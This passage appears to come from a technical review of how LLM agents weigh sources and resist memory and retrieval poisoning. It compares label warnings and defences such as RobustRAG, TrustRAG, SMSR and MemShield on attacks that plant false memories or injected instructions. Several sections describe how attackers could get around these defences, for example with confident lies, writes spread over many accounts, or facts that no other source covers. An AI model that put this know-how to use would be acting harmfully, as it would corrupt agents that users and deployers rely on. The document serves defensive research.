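Kwon also tried keeping the flat claim and adding a warning. In one version, the warning was a passive tag marking the entry as unverified. In the other, Kwon told the agent that the entry was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it. Kwon repeated the test with a correct memory to see whether the warnings made the agent escalate when it shouldn't.

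| Model | False memory, no warning: wrong grants | False memory, "unverified" tag: wrong grants | False memory, distrust instruction: wrong grants | Correct memory, "unverified" tag: needless escalations | Correct memory, distrust instruction: needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
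| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tag helped most with the two Claude models, but it also made them escalate many requests that they should have decided. The distrust instruction prevented every wrong grant because the agent stopped deciding anything. The memory was the only evidence, so following the instruction left the agent with no basis for a decision.

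Small changes in wording had large effects. In the budget task, stating within the claim that nobody had reconciled the figure cut GPT-4o mini's wrong approvals to zero. A similar note in brackets after the figure left them at 66%, the same as with no note. Kwon suggests that a model can ignore a tag beside a confident claim more easily than doubt within the claim itself. The two results come from separate tests, so this explanation is only plausible, but it suggests that designers should test the exact label they plan to use.

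Adding a second source worked much better. Kwon gave three of the models an authoritative directory and told them to check the memory against it. They made the right decision every time, with no needless escalations. Kwon reports that they also followed the directory when the memory had no warning. The directory was always correct, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who can poison both sources.

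### Does storage remove the doubt first?

Hedged wording can protect the agent only if the hedge is still there when the agent reads the memory. Summaries can strip a memory of its origin, and Kwon tested whether they also make it sound more certain. Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, restated the planted remark as an unhedged fact in 100% of cases, compared with 0% for a store that kept each message verbatim.

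These rates overstate how much doubt was lost. The planted messages included "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", which is casual but not tentative, and Kwon counted a memory as laundered if it no longer showed that somebody had said it. A smaller test with Zep, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, used claims that did express uncertainty. Zep turned 11 of 12 rumours into unhedged facts, but none of 12 "probably" claims.

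Verbatim storage wasn't a complete defence either. Without a warning, every model except Sonnet still granted 72% of requests, as many as with the rewritten memories. With the "unverified" tag, the average fell to 17% for verbatim storage and to 37% or 38% for the two products. Kwon also told the extraction model to preserve any hedge in the original message. This cut wrong grants on hedged hearsay from 45% to 10% while still letting the agent act on confident statements, so an attacker can get around it by writing a confident lie.

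### When two labelled claims conflict

Source labels have a clearer effect when the model has to choose between two claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that named different fictional sources and disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible, and the answer could not have come from training. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above individuals and social media users.

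Repetition overturned this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured its claim over the government's. The repetition shifted the probability of the answer by about 30 percentage points on average, although it added no evidence. But when two social media users appeared as joint sources of a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government's claim. An agent's memory easily fills up with copies, and labelling each one "untrusted" may not be enough to counter their effect. Merging copies into one entry that lists all its sources may help.

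The models in this test relied on general impressions of what kinds of source are credible. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models each source's track record instead. Two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, and everything else about their reports was equal. They then swapped the two records and measured how many percentage points the models' choices moved. They also asked the models separately which source had the better record.

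The log-odds rule gives a benchmark for this test. It assigns a weight of ln 7 ≈ 1.95 to a source with 7/8 accuracy and zero to one with 4/8. A model that followed the rule would always side with the better source, so swapping the two sources' records would shift its choices by 100 percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
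| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All six models could tell which source was better, but some made almost no use of that information. General ability doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.4 is a strong model and hardly reacted to source quality. In another part of the test, it responded much more to whether reports came from independent observations, with an effect of 70 points.

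Zhang and colleagues could change this behaviour with a prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about each source just before the question raised the effect of a swap from 1 to about 26 points. Organising the same facts by source did not increase the effect further, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B ended at a similar level. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point with every prompt tested.

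### Recognising a bad source without discounting it

Other experiments have found the same gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, reports that models can easily tell which sources are trustworthy when judging them one at a time, but that difficulty acting on this knowledge probably limits their performance.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models detect impossible statistics. In one scenario, an analyst reports a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a rate near 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. When six models reviewed the claim on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. When the analyst was one of four people disagreeing in a group chat, impossible statistics increased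 the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did, averaged over three subjects. Some models flagged the interval as suspicious in their reasoning but still moved their estimate towards the analyst's.

A prompt that listed the exact checks to perform made several models trust the analyst less, but it also tended to lower their trust in valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, and it resembles the effect of Kwon's distrust instruction. GPT-5.4 was more selective. Its reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and its reliance on valid ones by only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means following the analyst completely.

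### Why labels work in some tests and not in others

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Labels have the most influence when two claims conflict, because the model can follow one and reject the other. When only one claim is available, a model that distrusts it has to guess or give no answer.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested something close to the second case. They replaced the true answer in web search results with a plausible false one, so the main evidence against it was whatever the model had learned in training. Six models gave the false answer 75.4% of the time. The researchers then labelled the results and told the models to consider the labels. The rate was 70.3% when the label gave reliability as "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High". Naming the source made even less difference, as the rate was 72.4% for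 Wikipedia and 72.0% for Reddit.

The channel had a much larger effect with a code-running tool. The models used a wrong number 40% of the time when the tool returned it, but only 2% of the time when the same output came from the user. This is worrying for a designer who wants the model to be sceptical of tools, although the two set-ups also differed in whether the model could call the tool. With web search, the models used the false answer about equally often through either channel.

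A test that records only the final answer would miss a label's effect on the model's confidence and on its decision to search further. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels on fact-checking evidence. In 49 of 50 comparisons, both changed in the intended direction. The study treats a changed verdict as a fault, because an attacker might alter the labels while the evidence stays the same. For an agent's memory, a label that makes the model look for a second source could be more useful than one that makes it change its answer.

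A label can also include a date. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models an up-to-date value from an official tool and an outdated note that contradicted it. Adding the source and date to each entry raised accuracy from 41% to 95% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 79% for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Much of the gain probably came from the date. In a separate test on the largest model, making the outdated note look newer raised reliance on it by 56 percentage points, while giving it an official-sounding source added only 14. Like time decay, this reliance on dates could favour a planted memory. Removing the outdated note raised accuracy to at least 95% for all four models.

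Training can change how models treat sources, but results so far are mixed. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a claim appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%, even for kinds of source not in the training data. Yang, Song and colleagues tried several standard training methods to make models resist false search results. The most consistently helpful method lowered the rate of false answers by at most 4.7 points, and some others raised it. One likely reason for the difference is that ignoring repetition is a simple rule to learn, whereas rejecting a plausible false result often requires already knowing the answer.

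### Giving the judgement to a separate model

If the answering model can't be relied on to use a label, a designer can ask another model to check each memory first. AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, has a retrieval screen that works in this way. The screen receives the retrieved memories and the user's request, and drops a memory if any of these applies:

- It isn't directly relevant to the request.
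- It contains directives or rules for the agent's behaviour.
- It comes from an untrusted external source and makes a claim that nobody can verify.
- It contradicts existing trusted information.

The screen considers the memory's source when it applies these tests, so it can keep an instruction from the user but drop the same instruction from an outside e-mail. The label therefore affects which memories the screen keeps, whereas the answering model may use or ignore a tag.

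AM-Sentry also checks memories before storing them, under one of three policies. The strictest policy let in about 15% of the attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% for the first three models and about 20% for Llama. The screen therefore made up for much of what the storage check missed, at least with Llama, the weakest model.

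It's unclear how much of this came from source labels. Torres and colleagues never tested the screen without a storage policy. With the screen on, the simplest policy, which adds no source information to a memory, performed about as well as the middle one, which does, so the screen may have been relying mainly on the text. Under the stricter policies, a language model also scores each memory's origin, and that score is less dependable than a label that software attaches when the text arrives.

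The defence appeared to affect ordinary work only slightly. With the memory system A-Mem, a score for how closely the agent's answers matched the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 in most of the affected set-ups. But the test used a simulated working week of only 32 events, and Llama sometimes blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately. The attackers also didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could plant a false statement instead of an instruction, on a subject about which the store had no trusted information. The screen would then have to classify the claim as verifiable or not, and a strict standard would also remove the genuine notice of a metro strike.

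## How does channel weighting compare with other ways of making retrieval reliable?

Channel weighting scores each memory separately, by how it arrived. Most methods in document retrieval research instead compare the retrieved texts and accept what most of them agree on. Others try to detect planted texts by looking for excessive similarity or signs that one writer stored them all. Many of these methods come from work on web search, where several pages usually cover the same subject, but many facts in an agent's memory appear only once.

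Three cases from the travel assistant bring out the differences:

- Outnumbered: the user once said that her company pays at most €150 a night for a hotel. Five false memories from the web put the limit at €400.
- Outdated: she said in May that her flight leaves at 10:40. The airline's booking system now correctly gives 9:55.
- Stored once: she won't fly before nine, and no other memory mentions this.

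### Learning which sources to believe

Hand-set weights, such as the ones Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave to health sources, rest on somebody's judgement. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights from the sources themselves, without labelled answers. Their system, RA-RAG, prepares the weights in advance:

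1. It divides the store by source, for example by website or account, and writes test questions based on the documents.
2. A language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. An automatic check replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", and another groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the answer with the most weight behind it wins.
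4. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
5. With N sources, the new weight is N × w − 1. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 with the new weights until they settle.

To answer a real question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable, stops when it has found four with a relevant answer, and takes a weighted vote among them. With nine sources, one that matches the winning answer 90% of the time has a weight of 7.1, just enough to outvote two that match it half the time (3.5 each). A source that matches less than one time in nine has a negative weight.

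For their 2024 experiments, Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources of known reliability from three question-answering datasets. In the hardest test, each of nine sources was either 90% or 10% reliable. An unweighted vote became much less accurate once more than four sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG stayed fairly accurate. With 1,000 sources, stopping at four sources cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine and reduced accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

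The version published in 2025 also tests RA-RAG on real sources. RA-RAG checked claims against Google News and estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66. The true shares of correct claims were 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74.

Coordinated falsehoods would be harder to handle. The first vote gives every source the same weight, so if five of nine sources gave the same false answers to most test questions, those answers would win the vote and the four honest sources would get low scores. Later rounds would reinforce the mistake. The scores also stay fixed between updates, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable account could be hacked and spread many falsehoods before its score changed.

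### Answering from each text separately

RA-RAG needs to know which source each text came from. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, do without this. Their method, RobustRAG, stops a false passage from influencing how the model reads the others:

1. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage. It may say "I don't know".
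2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. It keeps the keywords found in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
4. The model answers the question again from those keywords alone, without the passages.

With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two. One false passage adds at most one to any count, so it can't introduce a keyword by itself.

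This limit makes a formal guarantee possible. For each test question, Xiang and colleagues find every keyword that an attacker could push over the threshold. They then run the model on every combination of those keywords and check that the answer is always right. Using Mistral-7B on the RealtimeQA dataset, they could guarantee for 38% of questions that nothing an attacker wrote in one injected passage among ten would produce a wrong answer.

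The guarantee doesn't cover the other questions, although the system answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked. It also doesn't cover attacks that use more passages than assumed, and it falls to zero when half the passages are false. An agent can't calculate it for a new question, because the calculation requires the right answer.

Reducing each answer to keywords loses information, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses a smaller model to compare every pair and mark contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and gives the full text of those documents to the main model. If two groups are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 5, but 3 contradicts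 5, it picks the group with document 3.

Shen and colleagues prove that this usually excludes every false document, under three conditions:

- At most a fifth of the documents are false.
- The smaller model makes few enough mistakes. With eight honest documents out of ten, it must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of honest pairs, and there is a separate limit on the contradictions it misses.
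- The number of documents is large enough. The probability of excluding every false document approaches 1 as that number grows.

The theorem covers which documents reach the main model, not whether its answer is right. For a search that returns ten documents, the experiments are probably better evidence than the theorem. In one, Shen and colleagues put a malicious instruction in the lowest-ranked of ten documents. With Llama-3.2-3B on RealtimeQA, accuracy fell from 64% to 13% with ordinary RAG, from 65% to 60% with RobustRAG, and from 70% to 68% with ReliabilityRAG. RobustRAG is weaker on long answers. When the model wrote biographies without an attack, it scored 56 out of 100 with RobustRAG and 73 with ReliabilityRAG.

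For larger searches, Shen and colleagues draw 20 small samples, favouring documents with higher reliability scores, and look for a consistent majority among the 20 answers. A designer could use trust weights as the scores.

### Removing texts that look alike

Voting fails when most of the retrieved texts are false. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter out planted texts by their similarity to one another. Planted texts aimed at one question tend to have similar embeddings, so TrustRAG sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters and removes a suspiciously tight one. It keeps a cluster whose documents share few words, since that might contain a single planted text among honest ones. Next, the model writes down relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining documents and discards whatever conflicts. It then answers from its own information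 or the documents, whichever it rates as more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows how the attack success rate changes as the share of planted documents rises.

| Defence | 20% planted | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 46% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
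| TrustRAG | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

TrustRAG did worst against the smallest attack, because a single planted text doesn't form a cluster. In the last column, it still answered 83% of questions correctly, although it had no true documents to work from. Those answers must have come from what the model learned in training, which won't include private facts such as a user's hotel budget.

TrustRAG has no formal guarantee. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a later method that keeps the cluster filter and adds checks on meaning and on conflicts between documents.

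### Signatures and random samples

The guarantees for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG assume a limit on how many of the retrieved texts are false. An agent that keeps writing to its own memory may have no such limit. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) presents a two-part defence designed for this situation, called Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval.

The first part is a digital signature. A server signs each memory with a secret key when the agent stores it, and retrieval ignores anything without a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, this cut the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from at least 93% to zero. It blocks only writers who don't have the key and can't get the server to sign for them. As with MemLineage's signatures, false text that the agent itself saves still passes. Entries from a hijacked plugin with write permission also pass, as Rahman and Kim point out in *Proof-of-Execution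 Memory* (2026).

The second part limits the damage from false memories with valid signatures:

1. The system retrieves the m closest signed memories, for example 20.
2. It picks k of them at random, for example five, and the model answers from those.
3. It repeats this for a total of five independent samples.
4. A judge, which is another language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The system returns an answer with the most common label.

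If t of the m memories are false, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one false memory among 20, this is 75%, so each sample has a 25% chance of including it. The attacker needs at least three of the five samples, and the probability of that is 10.4%. This is the certified bound, and it assumes the worst case, in which the model believes the false memory whenever it sees it. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

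The bound weakens quickly as the attacker adds memories, from 40% for two false memories among 20 to about 95% for five. Sharma's rule of thumb for keeping it near 10% is to retrieve about 19 candidates per false memory, or 95 for five. The designer also has to guess how many false memories there will be.

The judge is a bigger problem. Sharma's test scenarios included the correct and malicious answers, but a deployed judge would need some other way to recognise them. A judge that could recognise malicious answers could reject them, yet the published procedure returns a malicious answer if that label wins the vote. Counting identical answers is a poor substitute, because false answers tend to use the same words while "I don't know" can be worded in many ways. In one run of 15 scenarios, the false answer won 14 times when the system counted identical wording and twice when it counted the judge's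 labels. Grouping answers by meaning, as RA-RAG does, might work without a judge that has the correct answers.

### Looking for coordinated writes

*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) examines how the retrieved memories got into the store. Its detector checks whether they share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from the same context. It flags clear cases without a language model, sends borderline batches to a judge model and lets the rest through.

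The tests covered 12 kinds of attack on 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets. Adding the metadata checks to the judge raised the median share of attacks caught from 30% to 100% and cut judge calls by about two-thirds. The metadata checks accounted for most of the detection, since the judge alone caught none of the attacks with one model and 31% with another.

MemShield guarantees a limit on false alarms. Deshmukh and Das calibrate its judge on clean examples so that, on average, it wrongly flags at most about 8.2% of clean batches. This holds only if later clean batches resemble the calibration examples. The guarantee doesn't limit how many attacks get through, and the high detection rates are test results. An attacker who used several accounts and spread the writes over months might leave little for the detector to find.

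### What the methods need and what they cost

| Method | Evidence it uses | Main assumption | What it guarantees | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel weighting | How the memory arrived | Correct labels, and channels that differ in reliability | A minimum lead in similarity for low-trust text, not a right answer | No extra model calls |
| RA-RAG | Agreement between sources over many questions | Sources overlap and rarely share the same errors | Nothing formal | About 5 to 9 model calls |
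| RobustRAG | Agreement between answers to one question | Useful true passages outnumber false ones | Right answers to some test questions, for a set number of false passages | One call per passage, plus one |
| ReliabilityRAG | Largest consistent group, then rank | At most a fifth false, and few errors in detecting contradictions | A high chance of excluding all false documents in a large enough search | One call per document, plus one, and a check of every pair |
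| TrustRAG | Tight clusters and the model's own knowledge | Planted texts look alike, and the model knows the subject | Nothing formal | 3 model calls |
| SMSR | Signatures and votes over random samples | The attacker has no key, or plants few memories | At most a 10.4% chance of a malicious majority for one signed false memory among 20 | 10 model calls |
| MemShield | Who wrote the memories, when and in what context | Attackers leave traces of coordination | At most about 8.2% false alarms on average | Judge calls for borderline batches only |

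The number of calls is only a rough guide to speed. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, because each call reads just one short passage. Zhou and colleagues measured a slowdown of 11 to 12 times in their own set-up.

Any check made at retrieval also has to run again for every question, while a check made when the agent stores a memory runs only once. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that runs at storage and reports that it takes about two milliseconds per memory.

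### The three cases

None of these studies tested the travel assistant's cases, but the published rules largely determine the outcomes. For channel weighting, the table uses the product rule with weights of 0.7 for the user and 0.4 for tools, and assumes that both flight times match the question equally well.

| Method | Outnumbered (€150 is true) | Outdated (9:55 is true) | Stored once |
|---|---|---|---|
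| Channel weighting | €150 ranks first, followed by the false memories | 10:40 ranks first | Retrieved |
| RA-RAG | Depends on how many websites the false memories came from | Depends on two reliability scores | Accepted unchecked |
| RobustRAG | €400 | The model sees both times without their sources | Usually kept |
| ReliabilityRAG | €400 | Whichever memory ranks higher | Kept |
| TrustRAG | Probably €150 | No basis for a decision | Probably kept |
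| SMSR | Probably €400 | Probably no answer | Usually lost |
| MemShield | Flags the false memories if one writer stored them together | Nothing to flag | Nothing to flag |

Methods based on agreement can do worse than no defence when false memories outnumber true ones. With six answers, RobustRAG's threshold is 1.2, so a keyword must appear in at least two of them. "€150" appears once and "€400" five times, so RobustRAG removes the true limit before the model writes its final answer. ReliabilityRAG also selects the five false memories, because they form the largest consistent group. Ranking the user's remark first wouldn't help, because ReliabilityRAG uses rank only to break ties.

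Using trust weights in ReliabilityRAG's sampling version wouldn't help much either. The user's remark has a weight of 0.7 and the five false memories total 2.0, so her remark would make up only 26% of the draws. If each sample held two memories, 55% of samples would contain only false ones. The remark's weight would have to be five times that of a web page just to make up half of the draws.

RA-RAG does better if all five false memories came from one website, because that site gets only one vote. If they came from five websites, the user needs a much higher reliability score than theirs to outvote them. Suppose the store has only these six sources and her score is a perfect 1, which gives her a weight of 6 × 1 − 1 = 5. Three of the websites vote against her. If each has a reliability of w, their total weight is 3 × (6w − 1), so she wins only if w is below about 0.44.

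TrustRAG's cluster filter would probably remove the five false memories if their wording was similar. But genuine memories can form a cluster too. If the user has mentioned five times that she likes aisle seats, the filter might remove all five of those memories.

Channel weighting avoids these problems because the number of false memories doesn't change their weight. The user's remark still scores 0.350 and each false memory 0.328. But the advantage is secure only when k is 1. When k is 5, the model receives her remark along with four false memories.

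The outdated flight time is difficult for a different reason. Only two memories conflict, so neither has a majority. RA-RAG compares the overall reliability of the two sources, which doesn't show which one has newer information. TrustRAG requires the model to use its own knowledge, which doesn't include the flight time. Channel weighting favours the wrong time unless the designer has given the booking system its own weight for questions about flights.

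Agreement between sources is a poor test for personal memory because most of what the assistant knows about the user came from the user, and other sources have no reason to repeat it. RA-RAG would give her a reliability of 1 for any subject that only she discusses, whether or not she is right, because when only one source answers a test question, RA-RAG accepts that answer and counts it as a match. An attacker could exploit this by filling a website with statements on subjects that no other source covers. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem, which is that specialised topics have few other sources to check against.

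SMSR has the opposite problem, because its sampling suppresses a true memory stored once as strongly as a false one. Among 20 candidates, such a memory appears in at least three of the five samples only 10.4% of the time. Sharma reports that accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but that test used a store of ten genuine memories. Even with ten, a fact stored once would appear in at least three samples only half the time, so most of the test questions probably didn't depend on a single memory.

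Louck requires two independent confirmations before a sensitive action. This would also block such an action when it relies on a fact with only one source, but the system can then ask the user.

### Good and bad text on one channel

Agreement is more useful where channel weights help least, which is when the conflicting memories come from the same channel. Suppose the metro operator's website announces a strike on Friday, with a similarity of 0.95, and a planted page says that trains are running normally, with a similarity of 0.96. Both came from the web, so both get a weight of 0.4. Their scores are 0.380 and 0.384, and the false page ranks first. Any other positive weight for the web would leave them in the same order.

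RA-RAG could distinguish between these two pages because it scores each website instead of the whole channel. If the operator's past notices matched what news sites reported, RA-RAG would give the operator's site more weight in the vote. ReliabilityRAG could also reach the correct answer if several news sites had reported the strike.

This suggests that the assistant could compare websites with each other on public matters such as strikes, and rely on the channel for the user's own preferences and limits. In the hotel case, the five web pages would then not override the user, even if they all agreed. The system would have to recognise which kind of fact each one was, and it could get this wrong.

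### Comparisons that nobody has run

MemPoison, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, comes closest to a direct comparison. The defences it tests include one inspired by RA-RAG, which reweights memories by the estimated reliability of their source, and another that checks each new memory for consistency before storing it. The table shows how often the false memory produced the attacker's answer, averaged over the models.

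| Defence | All attacks | One false record | Falsehood split over several records | Dormant until triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Reweighting by source reliability | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check before storage | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Reweighting, storage check and anomaly filter | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Reweighting hardly affected attacks that used a single record. It did better than any other single defence in the study against falsehoods split over several records, which often fail if one piece is kept out of the context. Combining defences worked best overall, and accuracy without an attack stayed within a percentage point of the undefended agents' 94.4%.

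Gao and colleagues didn't test RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, TrustRAG, SMSR or MemShield. The reweighting they tested also differs from giving each channel a fixed weight, so its small gain against single records doesn't show how well channel weighting would work.

Sharma compared SMSR with only one other published approach, an imitation of A-MemGuard, which checks answers based on memory against the model's own knowledge. With one false memory in a store of 20 genuine ones, the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against the imitation and 8.0% against SMSR, which has the formal bound. Sharma discusses RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG but doesn't test them. *MEMSAD* doesn't include a comparison with A-MemGuard because no public code was available at the time.

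No published test appears to compare channel weighting with these other methods on the same poisoned memories. A fair test would need correct channel labels, harmless text on the untrusted channels, and many facts stored only once. RA-RAG, RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and TrustRAG were tested on question-answering datasets that consist mainly of public facts that several documents can confirm, which favours methods based on agreement.
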